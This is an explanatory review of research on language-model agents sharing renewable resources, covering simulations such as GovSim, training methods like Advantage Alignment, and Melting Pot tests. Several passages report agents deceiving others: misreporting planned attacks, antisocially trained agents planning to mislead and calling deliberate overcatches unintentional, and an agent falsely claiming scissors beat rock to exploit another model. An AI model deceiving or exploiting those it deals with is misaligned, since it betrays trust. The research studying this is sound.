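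The instruction to divide the task has two parts, one of which tells agents to check whether they are competing for the same resource. Without that part, average survival fell from 85 to 58 per cent. Yuan and colleagues explain that the agents still coordinated their shares, but they divided up the whole pool instead of only the amount it could regrow.

### Norms and lies

GovSim's agents know the regrowth rule and their goal. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* withheld the link between actions and payoffs, so agents had to infer it from outcomes. Each round they could punish one another, see how well some of the others were doing, and vote on a norm written in ordinary words. In tests with three models, groups that could vote but not learn from successful peers lasted 27 rounds on average, out of a maximum of 50. Groups that could learn from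 peers but not vote lasted 18, and groups that could do neither lasted 16. Copying successful agents is risky in a commons because the most successful agent may be the one overfishing.

The norms could also be too cautious. An agent that has learned from human writing that restraint is good still needs to know how much the lake requires. Where fish regrew quickly, groups of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o settled early on conservative norms and lasted about 30 rounds. DeepSeek-R1 groups adjusted their target, later raised it carefully, and often reached round 50. Some groups of smaller models started with altruistic norms and caught so little that agents starved.

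Agents that talk can also lie, though in GovSim they can lie about little except their intentions, because the simulation announces everyone's catch. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, studied a more hostile game in which agents build up industry, attack one another and deplete a shared biosphere. Agents misreported their planned attacks even when nobody had told them they could lie. Announcing plans still reduced the risk of extinction, and showing agents the state of the biosphere reduced both depletion and lying. The biosphere doesn't regrow, although the researchers deliberately told the agents that it could, so the study is better evidence about deception under competition than about managing a renewable stock.

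### An energy reserve without communication

In the July 2026 energy-reserve experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, four copies of one model each try to keep their own electricity service going without communicating. By day, each agent has a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours to store in its own battery or give to the shared reserve. At night it needs 10 kilowatt-hours, of which it can switch off up to 3. Its battery covers what it can, and the agent may request the rest from the reserve. If requests exceed the reserve, each agent gets the same fraction of its request and buys the remainder from the grid at a high price.

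An agent that stores its whole surplus still needs 2.75 kilowatt-hours a night, so the group needs 11. The researchers held this demand fixed and varied how fast the reserve regrows, so demand ranged from 0.8 to 1.2 times peak regrowth. They told the agents that heavy use lowers the reserve's future capacity, but didn't ask them to cooperate or tell them that the run would last 24 rounds.

Three model families each played ten runs per condition across six conditions, for 180 runs. Four conditions covered the levels of scarcity, a fifth combined fast regrowth with higher demand, and a sixth repeated the scarcest level with more reasoning effort. The table gives the average reserve gap, where 0 means the stock never closed below its most productive level. The last row shows the researchers' calculation for self-interested users with a discount factor (γ) of 0.90.

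| | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2, fast regrowth | 1.2, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 | 0.630 | 0.463 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.630 | 0.102 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.717 | 0.581 |
| Calculated users, γ = 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 | 0.193 | – |

At 1.2 times peak regrowth, 29 of the 30 runs with ordinary reasoning effort drained the reserve almost completely. Sustained overuse caused this, rather than any single large withdrawal. Requests averaged 1.21 times peak regrowth over the first twelve rounds, and the stock fell below its most productive level between rounds 5 and 7. As a result, the agents bought more than 93 per cent of their grid electricity in the second half of the run.

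The agents could have avoided depleting the reserve with small cuts in their electricity use. At the scarcest level, demand exceeds peak regrowth by 1.83 kilowatt-hours a night. Each agent could have covered its part by switching off about half a kilowatt-hour of the 3 it could do without. An empty reserve regrows nothing, which leaves each agent 2.75 kilowatt-hours short every night. The reserve also lasts in the researchers' planner calculation for all four main conditions.

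More reasoning clearly helped only Gemini, whose gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102. The small changes for GPT and Grok could be chance.

### Were the agents impatient?

The researchers called the groups impatient because their reserve gaps resemble those calculated for self-interested users with γ between about 0.90 and 0.92. But they don't claim to have measured how much the models discount the future, and they note that limited planning, a partial understanding of renewal or a failure to coordinate could produce the same gaps.

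The study's data give further reasons for caution about attributing the results to impatience. In the fast-regrowth condition, calculated users with a discount factor (γ) of 0.90 have a gap of only 0.193, while the models' gaps were 0.630 or more. A discount factor low enough to explain the models' gaps would predict more depletion than they caused in the other conditions, so no single level of impatience fits all the results. Gemini's improvement with more reasoning is also easier to explain as better planning than as increased patience.

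The instructions may have caused part of the problem. According to them, the reserve gets more inflow when it has room and none when it is full. They omit that inflow also shrinks as the reserve empties, which makes this a commons dilemma. An agent taking the description literally could conclude that drawing the reserve down speeds up its recovery, but below 30 kilowatt-hours, drawing it down slows recovery. Agents see each day's expected inflow but have no record of earlier rounds, so they can't see it fall over time. The calculated users, by contrast, respond to the exact regrowth equation.

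An agent that always requests whatever it needs would produce much the same pattern, roughly preserving the reserve when demand is at or below peak regrowth and draining it when demand is higher. The good results at 0.8 and 1.0 aren't evidence of restraint, because those conditions hardly require any. At the scarcest level, GPT and Grok did request slightly less than they needed, but the reduction was too small to preserve the reserve.

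Two tests would help identify why the agents take too much. Stating the full regrowth curve in the instructions would test whether they had misunderstood it. Placing one model among three scripted users who limit what they take, and telling it so, would test whether it takes too much because it distrusts the others. If the model still took too much in both tests, unwillingness to limit its use or poor planning would be more likely explanations.

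### Habit, wording and free-riding

In a related game, language-model agents follow fixed habits that look like cooperation. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players start with 40 units each and can contribute up to 4 to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a disaster destroys everyone's savings with some probability. This is a public goods dilemma with no stock to regrow. On average, contributing an equal share of 20 each benefits the group only if the probability of disaster is above one half.

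Four of the five models paid about 20 units at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero, which cost them money and protected nobody. When asked separately, three of the models mostly identified which choice earned more as the risk changed, but they kept paying the same amount. A model can therefore understand a game without acting on that understanding, so testing its knowledge can't replace testing its behaviour. When told that only its own cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 cut its zero-risk payment from 21 units to almost nothing.

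The story used to present a problem can also change how agents behave. Curvo and colleagues replaced the lake with a shared house where rubbish builds up and agents have to give something up to remove it. They describe the two problems as mathematically equivalent, yet eight of the eleven models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B, kept the house habitable all year in every run. Some groups discussed a rota, which no group did in the fishery. The researchers suggest that the models give more weight to losses than to gains. The models could also have learned from their training data that people commonly take turns at household chores.

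*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* used the same fishery but told agents how they regarded one another. In groups of three, agents with friendly relations clearly outscored agents with hostile ones in 10 of 12 combinations of model and type of relation. The regrowth rule and payoffs were identical, so misjudged regrowth alone can't explain why the hostile groups did worse. However, describing relations as friendly didn't reliably improve scores over not mentioning relations, so it is a weak remedy for an ordinary group.

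More reasoning doesn't always improve cooperation either. Huynh and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, *Corrupted by Reasoning*, which found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can free-ride more in public goods games. This is compatible with Gemini's improvement in the energy experiment. A selfish player who thinks carefully will see that contributing is a loss in a typical public goods game, but may see that restraint is worthwhile in a commons if the others also hold back. Whether reasoning helps or harms the group may therefore depend on whether cooperating benefits the individual player.

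Group size affects that recommendation, because an agent in a large group gets back only a small share of whatever it leaves. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three small models write complete strategies for a renewable-resource game, with instructions to favour the group in some cases and themselves in others. Gemini's group-minded strategies did well in groups of 4 but achieved only about half the possible welfare in groups of 64, even with no selfish strategies present.

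The researchers then simulated users who copy whichever model and attitude earns more. In groups of 4, 56 per cent of users ended up with group-minded agents, and welfare reached 91 per cent of the possible range. In groups of 64, 19 per cent of users did, and welfare reached 15 per cent. Assistants that show restraint when first deployed could therefore be replaced by selfish ones if users can switch freely.

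None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026. Such models should misjudge regrowth less often, since the larger models in GovSim kept the resource going longer than the smaller ones. But better arithmetic won't remove a selfish agent's advantage in a large group, and it may help the agent notice it sooner.

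## Training language-model agents to show restraint

The agents in GovSim relied on whatever restraint they had learned from general training. Further training can strengthen or remove that restraint. The table lists the main ways to change how a language-model agent treats others.

| Method | What the model learns from | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Nothing new; the prompt describes the behaviour | GovSim and two-player games |
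| Supervised examples | Worked answers that follow from a chosen goal | Two-player games, pricing and moral dilemmas |
| Documents | Text about how people behave | Trust games and GovSim's fishery |
| Moral or group rewards | Its own choices, scored by a moral rule or by everyone's payoff | Small games and written dilemmas |
| Opponent shaping | Its own choices, scored partly by their effect on another learner | Two-player games; small networks in an orchard |

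### Ordinary training makes language models greedy

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested what happens when language models learn independently, each from its own reward. They used small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The training algorithm was a version of GRPO, which compares each attempt with the average of similar attempts. Copies of one model played ten rounds of a two-player game, and there were three games:

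- In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. A lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. The researchers labelled the actions A and B so that the models would not simply recognise the game.
- In Split No-Comm, the agents divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points to each agent, and both can see the values. If their claims exceed the supply, the game divides the items in proportion to the claims.
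- In Trust-and-Split, the agents divide coins. Each holds a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and a coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. They exchange messages before making their claims.

The greedy strategy in both splitting games is to claim everything. If both agents do that, each gets half of every item, including items worth ten times as much to the other agent.

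Every model family ended up greedy in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models cooperated more at first, then drifted towards defection. In the splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before returning to it. Agents in Trust-and-Split learned to tell each other honestly which hand they held and then claim all the coins anyway.

The cooperative habits these small models had from earlier training therefore did not last when the reward favoured greed. Independent learners in Harvest also learned to be greedy, though they started without such habits. But greed depletes nothing in the splitting games, because every round starts with a full set of items.

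### Instructions and worked examples

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model. Piche and colleagues told an untrained model to play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. The model roughly managed this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it did not cooperate reliably in the splitting games, even though the prompts explained what counted as cooperating.

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) found a different weakness in GPT-4o, which hardly responded when the payoffs of a game changed. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first, it cooperated on the first move 97 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for people. Its choices still did not follow the payoffs when it was told to be self-interested or to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way.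 Such an agent might limit what it takes from a lake without considering how much the lake can yield.

They then trained two versions of GPT-4o on worked examples. One was to maximise its own expected payoff. The other was to maximise

u = (1 − κ)·(own payoff, given how the other is likely to act) + κ·(own payoff if the other acts the same way)

with κ, the weight on the moral part, at 0.5. The training data took four steps to make:

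1. Draw random payoffs that form a Prisoner's Dilemma.
2. Calculate the best strategy for the chosen goal, assuming that the other player cooperates as often as people did in an earlier experiment.
3. Write out the calculation and the resulting choice as a model answer.
4. Fill 80 per cent of the set with cases where other goals, such as pure altruism, would lead to a different choice.

Each version learned from only 400 examples. When moving first, the moral version cooperated 98 per cent of the time. When moving second, it cooperated 89 per cent of the time if the other player had cooperated and 6 per cent if the other player had defected. The self-interested version never cooperated when moving second but always did when moving first, even though its stated beliefs made that a mistake. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training set contained too many cases where cooperating first was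 the best choice.

On the 100-tonne lake, the moral formula would favour restraint in November. A fisher who leaves a tonne in the water gets back 0.4 tonnes in December if nobody else does the same, and 2 tonnes if everyone does. With κ at 0.5, leaving it is worth 1.2 tonnes, compared with 1 tonne for taking it. Leaving it is worth more than taking it whenever κ is above 0.375.

A model trained this way is less certain to apply the formula to a lake. Lu and colleagues also had their agents set prices in a simulated market with two sellers. Each seller earns most if both charge a high price, so the moral formula favours prices above the competitive level. But when the prompt stressed competition, the moral agent priced well below that level. It seems to have learned some broader idea of moral conduct, and the formula may not predict its behaviour in a new setting.

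### Training on documents about people

Of the researchers in this group, only Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, placed their trained models in a renewable commons. They trained the models on documents describing why people use AI assistants, and did not train them to behave in a particular way. The models they call prosocial read about users who mostly wanted to help others, while the documents for the antisocial models described users who mostly wanted to exploit them.

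Each set had 12,358 training documents, such as news articles, research papers and forum threads, and both sets covered the same everyday tasks. The researchers trained three copies of Qwen3-32B on each set. Some copies then produced article-like text instead of short answers, so the researchers also gave every model, including the original, 100 steps of reinforcement learning on using tools in the correct format. Groups of five agents then fished in GovSim.

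| Group | Runs reaching month 12 | Average months survived | Tonnes per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five original agents | 5 of 5 | 12.0 | 113 |
| Five prosocial agents | 6 of 15 | 9.3 | 82 |
| Five antisocial agents | 0 of 15 | 1.1 | 20 |
| Four original, one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 11.7 | 109 |
| Four original, one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 3.7 | 34 |

The original model already preserved the lake well, and groups of prosocial agents, trained on text about helpful people, did worse. One of their six successful runs ended with an empty lake, because success was judged by the stock before the last catch. The training may have damaged skills that the task needs. Negotiation made up 79 per cent of the original agents' messages but only 36 per cent of the prosocial agents', and some formatting failures remained after the repair. A lone prosocial agent kept to 10 tonnes in the first month and caught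 close to what its neighbours did after that, so it could follow a limit in a group that maintained one.

The result for antisocial agents is much clearer. A lone antisocial agent took 23 tonnes on average in the first month, and in every run its private notes for that month included a plan to mislead the others. In later months, it caught more than it had last promised 82 per cent of the time. One agent chose to catch 12 tonnes instead of the agreed 10 because it expected to pass off the difference as a minor oversight, and it later told the others that the excess was unintentional.

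Training the lone agent on text about badly behaved AI systems instead had a weaker effect, and 5 of 15 groups reached month 12. The comparison is harder in OLMo-3.1-32B, the second model tested, because groups of its original agents collapsed the lake about half the time. The study is good evidence that training text can remove a model's restraint, but it offers no evidence that training text can instill it.

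### Rewarding moral conduct or the group's total

Reinforcement learning can reward restraint directly. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained language models on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with hand-written rewards instead of rewards inferred from people's ratings. The rewards were based on utilitarian ethics, which judges an act by its consequences for everyone, and deontological ethics, which judges it by whether it respects a duty. Training with these rewards could make an agent unlearn a selfish strategy it had already learned. Some of the moral strategies also carried over to other simple games.

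In the lake example, a utilitarian reward could be the five fishers' combined catch, but this would still reward emptying the lake in December. A deontological reward could be a penalty for exceeding an equal share of the regrowth, which depends on someone calculating that share correctly.

An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, object that Tennant and colleagues tested on games too similar to the training game to prove that the lesson generalises. They instead used 680 written dilemmas, each with two possible actions and no clear right answer. Claude Sonnet 4 identified the action that each of three moral theories would favour. They then trained Qwen3-4B with rewards for choosing the favoured action and for reasoning as the theory requires. On new dilemmas, the model's alignment score rose by 0.757 for utilitarian training and 0.450 for deontological training. The score is a normalised comparison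 between theories, so these gains are not percentages of decisions, and it can exaggerate small differences in choices. Each dilemma also involves only one choice, with no stock to manage and no other agents learning at the same time.

The choice of training game seems to matter a great deal. In *Pedagogical Games* (2026), a model trained with moral rewards on purely numerical games committed up to 35 per cent fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive settings. This happened only when the training games were repeated public goods games, not two-player reciprocity games, and when they suited the model's ability. The result gives reason to doubt that training on two-player games will carry over to a lake with five fishers, although public goods games also lack a renewable stock.

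The simplest group reward is the sum of everyone's payoffs. Piche and colleagues tried it in Trust-and-Split, where two agents trained on it each earned 49.9 points per round, close to the maximum. When one of them played against a greedy agent, trained only on its own payoff, it earned 17.5 points and the greedy agent earned 50.6.

### Advantage Alignment, term by term

Opponent shaping is meant to produce cooperation that is harder to exploit. In LOLA, an early method, an agent simulates how its actions will change the other agent's next learning step. Piche and colleagues point out that the computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of the network's parameters, which rules it out for language models.

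Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a cheaper way that needs no simulation. They assume that the other agent is trying to increase its own return, and that it picks an action more often the more it expects to gain from it. An agent can then influence the other by changing which actions pay off. The derivation ends in a small change to ordinary reinforcement learning. When agent 1 acts in round t, training gives the action this much credit:

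credit = A¹ₜ + βγ · A²ₜ · Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ

- A¹ₜ is agent 1's advantage, meaning how much better it did from round t onwards than it would normally expect. Ordinary training uses this term alone.
- A²ₜ is the other agent's advantage in the same round.
- The sum adds up agent 1's advantages in earlier rounds, with recent ones counting most. It is positive if the relationship has gone well for agent 1 so far.
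- β sets the strength of the added term, and γ is the discount factor.

The added term makes agent 1 more or less likely to repeat its action, depending on two signs:

| | The other agent gained | The other agent lost |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier rounds went well for agent 1 | More likely | Less likely |
| Earlier rounds went badly for agent 1 | Less likely | More likely |

In an example with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, agent 1 makes a concession that lowers its own advantage by 1 and raises the other agent's by 2. If agent 1's advantage in the only earlier round was +2, the discounted sum is 1.8 and the credit is −1 + 0.9 × 2 × 1.8 = 2.24, so training reinforces the concession. If the earlier advantage was −2, the credit is −4.24 and training discourages it. The agent learns to return favours and to stop conceding to a partner that exploits it.

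If the strength β is too low, the agents become greedy as before. Piche and colleagues found that if it is too high, agents can exploit the formula by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative advantages is positive.

Duque and colleagues also prove that the added term contributes nothing when the agents are already at an equilibrium. Over-harvesting by every agent can be an equilibrium on the lake, so the term would not push a group stuck there towards restraint.

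### Adapting the method to language models

Piche and colleagues needed a way to estimate advantages without training a second network to predict returns, which tends to be unstable for language models. Their training loop works like this:

1. Start a batch of games with different random seeds, and play several complete games from each seed. Games with the same seed have the same item values or hands.
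2. Subtract from each game's return the average return of the other games with that seed. If three games return 60, 50 and 40, the first has an advantage of 60 − 45 = 15. Luck in the deal cancels out, leaving mainly the effect of what the agents did.
3. In about half the games, replace the opponent with an earlier copy of the agent, so that it doesn't learn to handle only its latest self.
4. Update the model using the credit formula.

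Training requires both agents' rewards, but the trained agent sees only what an ordinary player would see. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B eight times on each game. The table shows average points per round. In Split No-Comm, the unconditional cooperators are a fixed program, while in Trust-and-Split they are the agents trained on summed payoffs.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
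| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two unconditional cooperators | about 128 each | 49.9 each |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Unconditional cooperator against greedy agent | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment agent against greedy agent | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment agent against unconditional cooperator | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |

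Advantage Alignment gives up some of the benefit of full cooperation to protect agents against greedy partners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned something close to tit-for-tat, but they also took advantage of partners that never retaliated. In a mixed population, they might likewise exploit neighbours who always show restraint.

Each part of the method mattered in at least one game. Without earlier copies as opponents, agents in Split No-Comm fell back to greedy play. Without the shared seeds, agents in Trust-and-Split hardly improved. With β at zero, agents became greedy in all three games.

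About two of the eight runs ended in greedy play while the others mostly cooperated, a split the averages don't show. A developer would therefore have to test each trained agent before using it. All three runs with another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down under the same settings and produced malformed text.

The most demanding test was to train a new agent to beat a fixed one. When the fixed agent was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with low reasoning effort, the new agent learned to exploit it in Trust-and-Split, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the false claim and the unfair division that followed. Against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent found no such weakness and learned to cooperate, a difference that a test against ordinary partners would have missed.

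Opponent shaping can also be used to exploit other agents. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small Gemma model as a "shaper". Its opponent learned after every 20-round episode, while the shaper learned only after five episodes, so its learning could take into account how its behaviour had changed the opponent's. In games where the players' interests conflicted, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper steered its opponent into strategies it could exploit. In games that rewarded coordination, the same method raised both players' payoffs. The outcome depends on the shaper's goal and the game, so the ability to shape others does not by itself prevent exploitation.

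### What nobody has trained yet

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model by reinforcement learning inside a renewable commons. Kumar and colleagues used the fishery only as a test after training. The other language-model studies above trained their models on two-player games, public goods games or written dilemmas, none of which involves a renewable stock.

Researchers have trained simpler learners in a commons. Duque and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to small networks in Commons Harvest Open, an orchard game that punishes over-harvesting, and report state-of-the-art results. The method can therefore work with a shared stock, at least for small networks. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained agents directly on GovSim's fishery, using a table that stores a value for each situation. Their Kant-Q method looks for the action that would be best if every agent took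 it, much like the moral formula with κ at 1. Each agent caught 120 tonnes over the year, the best sustainable result. But the method learns one action for all the agents, so the result does not show how such an agent would fare among neighbours that fish differently.

The drift towards greed probably carries over to language models in a commons, since it has the same cause as the collapse in Harvest and appeared in every model family tested. It is much less clear that learned cooperation carries over, because an agent that has learned to share coins hasn't practised judging how many fish to leave. An experiment is still needed that trains agents in groups, varies the regrowth rule, and includes neighbours that take too much.

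### Restraint that others can exploit

Such an experiment would also require choosing between unconditional restraint and restraint that depends on what the others do. This choice is easier in two-player games.

An agent that shows restraint unconditionally can end up with less and still fail to protect the resource. If one fisher always takes 10 tonnes a month while the other four take 12 each, that fisher catches less than the others and the lake still empties. Training on documents may make models more prone to unconditional restraint. In a trust game, Kumar and colleagues' prosocial models still sent $4.30 out of $10 to a person whose last ten exchanges had been exploitative, although they sent nothing when they saw only three such exchanges.

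Tit-for-tat avoids this, but it can wipe out the fish in a lake. Suppose all five fishers match the largest catch of the month before, and one of them takes 12 tonnes in January by mistake. Everyone takes 12 tonnes in February and March, and no fish are left in April. Two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can return to full payoffs in the round after they stop retaliating, but the fishers can't, because retaliation has used up the fish they would need. It also harms innocent neighbours as much as the offender.

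A safer rule is for fishers to base their catch on the stock. After the same mistake, the lake starts February at 96 tonnes. If the fishers take 9.2 tonnes each, it is full again in March. But a fisher who deliberately takes 12 tonnes every month can exploit this rule. The other four would each have to cut back to 9.5 tonnes a month to preserve the lake. Over the year, they would land 114 tonnes each, while the offender would land 144.

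If an agent can retaliate only by taking a larger catch, training it to retaliate also trains it to over-harvest. Fines and temporary exclusion avoid this problem because they punish the offender without anyone taking more fish. Agents could then base their catches on the size of the stock and respond to cheating separately. Advantage Alignment doesn't separate these decisions by itself.

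## Testing whether agents value the resource or only respond to incentives

Five agents can keep the 100-tonne lake full all year for different reasons. They may be avoiding a fine, saving the fish for themselves, copying neighbours who hold back, or lacking the skill to catch more. The reserve gap is 0 in every case, but the agents will behave differently once the fines stop, the neighbours change or the season nears its end. Anyone who plans to rely on their restraint therefore needs to know what causes it.

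### Four explanations and a test for each

| Why the agent may hold back | What the researcher changes | What happens if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| It fears a sanction | Switches off fines and exclusion | Its catch rises |
| It is saving fish for itself | Lets it leave before the loss arrives | Its catch rises in its last month |
| It copies its partners | Replaces them with partners that over-harvest | Its catch follows theirs |
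| It can't harvest any faster | Has it harvest alone, with no reason to hold back | It is still slow |

Researchers can switch off sanctions, just as they can disable the tagging beam in the orchard game. A language-model agent has to know that sanctions are off, so it helps to ask it afterwards what would have happened if it had over-harvested. A trained network can learn that they are off only through further training without them.

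A researcher can remove an agent's own stake by telling it in January that another agent will replace it in February. An agent that was only saving fish for itself should then take as much as it can. A network can respond to its coming departure only if its inputs include a countdown and its training included episodes in which it left at different times. The language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested responded strongly to this kind of change, defecting when a game had only one round, and they justified most decisions at least partly by self-interest. But they had been instructed to maximise their own points, so the result doesn't show what they would do without those instructions.

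Changing the partners takes more care, because partners that over-harvest also lower the stock, and an agent may be reacting to the lower stock. A researcher can start two sets of runs with the same 80 tonnes of fish in the lake and show the agent a different record of its neighbours' catches in each. Seeing large catches also gives the agent reason to expect that its neighbours will take whatever it saves, so the comparison is clearest in the agent's last month, when it can no longer benefit from saving fish.

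An agent that harvests slowly because it lacks skill can seem restrained, as in roughly the first 900 episodes of the original orchard. Testing the agent alone on a map where apples grow back on a fixed schedule can help separate the two, because it has no reason to leave any apples there. If it is slow on that map only out of habit, a little more training there should speed it up.

An agent can also have several incentives to hold back at once. If it limits its catch both to avoid fines and to have fish to harvest next month, it will keep doing so when the researcher removes only one of those incentives. The tests therefore also need a version with no sanctions, no future stake and no partners that limit their own catch.

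### Melting Pot and unfamiliar partners

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a large test of how agents behave when their partners change. Melting Pot has 21 games and more than 80 test scenarios. Agents train with one another on a game's map for as long as their developers like. They then stop learning and play with unfamiliar agents that the designers trained separately to have particular habits. The map stays the same, so a new map can't explain a failure. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) uses the term "social generalization" for the ability being tested, which is coping with unfamiliar social situations.

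There are three kinds of scenario:

- In resident mode, the tested agents outnumber the strangers, so the test is whether their cooperation survives a few newcomers.
- In visitor mode, the strangers are the majority, and the tested agents have to fit in with existing habits.
- In universalization mode, every player runs a copy of the same trained policy. A group that relied on a few members to do a particular job will fail here.

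The suite includes Commons Harvest, with the same regrowth probabilities as the SocialJax orchard. In the open version, which has 16 players, agents trained on a shared reward with the V-MPO algorithm collected 65.7 apples each when they played among themselves. With strangers, they collected 24.5 in one scenario and 13.4 in another. Selfish agents collected about 16, while agents that moved at random collected 30.0. The random agents had no skill or preferences, but they did better than the skilled selfish agents simply because they stripped the patches more slowly.

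The drop with strangers is harder to interpret. The agents may have stopped holding back, or they may have kept holding back while the strangers took the apples. Leibo and colleagues favour the second explanation, exploitation, for similar drops in two other games, where agents trained on a shared reward had learned only how to cooperate. For Commons Harvest, counting how often each tested agent took the last apple in a patch would show which explanation is right.

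In the closed version of the orchard, a single agent can defend a room full of apples. Selfish V-MPO agents collected 99.4 apples each there, more than the cooperative agents did in the open orchard. The maps differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the result is what one would expect of agents that look after apples they can pick later.

Melting Pot normally reports scores on a scale from the worst agent tested to the best. The designers expected the top scores to come from "exploiters", agents trained directly on the test scenario to maximise their own return. In the open orchard, the exploiters did poorly because they over-harvested. A high score therefore means only that an agent did well compared with the others, all of which may have harvested badly.

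### A contest that rewarded the wrong behaviour

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition held in 2023. Its four games were Cleanup, Allelopathic Harvest, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players collect tokens, and Territory: Rooms, where agents claim plots and can permanently destroy them. It did not include Commons Harvest. The organisers tested entries from 23 teams on 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen, with 80 episodes per entry. They scaled scores to the range of the *Melting Pot 2.0* baselines, so a score above 1 beats the best baseline (*Beyond the high score*, 2025). Eight teams scored above 1.

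The highest-ranked approach used hand-written rules, including some for telling its own agents from strangers. Teams with high scores often left the strangers with low returns. In one recorded episode, two agents from the same team eliminated the only stranger and then shared the territory peacefully. The contest's score included only the tested agents' returns, so it rewarded this behavior. A commons test would also need to measure the strangers' catch and the remaining stock.

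The contest also shows that a high score is weak evidence of motive, because the winner was a list of fixed rules, which has no preferences. Trivedi and colleagues learned more by estimating separate abilities for eight of the entries. The overall winner was good at defence and at adapting to strangers but was the worst of the eight in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

A successor contest in 2024 used language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports that the agents did moderately well at negotiation but poorly when they had to persuade others or enforce norms. The entrants didn't know the test situations in advance, so their agents had to work out during play what counted as cooperation.

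### Measuring the price of restraint

These tests show whether an agent's restraint depends on an incentive, but not how strong any remaining preference is. A researcher can measure its strength by raising the immediate gain from over-harvesting in steps and recording the gain at which the agent starts to over-harvest. The results in the following example are invented.

In January, the lake holds 100 tonnes of fish. Four scripted neighbours take 10 tonnes each. The agent can take 10 tonnes, or take all 60 that remain and end the fishery. If the lake survives, everyone takes exactly 10 tonnes a month from February to December, so the agent has only this one decision. If it empties the lake, it loses 110 tonnes of later catches and its neighbours together lose 440.

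The researcher sets what the extra 50 tonnes are worth to the agent: first as much as 25 tonnes of ordinary fish, then 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. Each offer is a fresh run with no memory of the others. The switching point is the gain at which the agent empties the lake in half the runs, estimated from a curve fitted through the results. The researcher then finds it in four versions of the problem:

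- **Stake kept.** The agent stays for the year.
- **Stake removed.** A newcomer takes the agent's place in February, so all 550 tonnes of the loss fall on others.
- **No later users.** Everyone leaves after January, and nobody will ever fish the lake again.
- **Lake lost anyway.** Engineers will drain the lake in February whatever the agent does.

| Invented agent | Stake kept | Stake removed | No later users | Lake lost anyway |
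|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants only its own catch | 110 | under 25 | under 25 | under 25 |
| Cares about other users | 286 | 220 | under 25 | under 25 |
| Cares about the lake | 310 | 200 | 200 | under 25 |
| Always takes 10 tonnes | over 800 | over 800 | over 800 | over 800 |

The agent that cares about other users and the one that cares about the lake behave almost identically when others will use the lake later. When there are no later users, the first empties the lake for the smallest gain on offer, while the second still refuses any gain worth less than 200 tonnes. The last column shows that the agent with a fixed habit leaves the fish even when doing so saves nothing. Without that column, this agent would appear to have the strongest preference of all.

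If the agent's concerns simply add up, its switching point with the stake kept is

G = 110a + 440w + v

where a is the weight on a tonne of its own later catch, w is the weight on a tonne of anyone else's, and v is what the lake is worth to it with no users. With the stake removed, G = 550w + v, and with no later users, G = v. For the agent that cares about other users, v is 0 and w is 220/550 = 0.4. The first equation then gives 286 = 110a + 176, so a is 1, and the agent is perfectly patient about its own catches. A study would need an estimate of a before it could call the energy-reserve agents impatient. If a comes out negative or well above 1, the concerns probably don't simply add up, and the researcher should report only the switching points.

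A designer may not want the agent that cares about the lake itself, because it would refuse 150 tonnes of food that nobody else would ever use, an extreme form of under-use. An agent that cares about other users is usually a better fit for a shared system. But valuing the resource itself could be useful insurance when the agent can't tell whether anyone will need it later.

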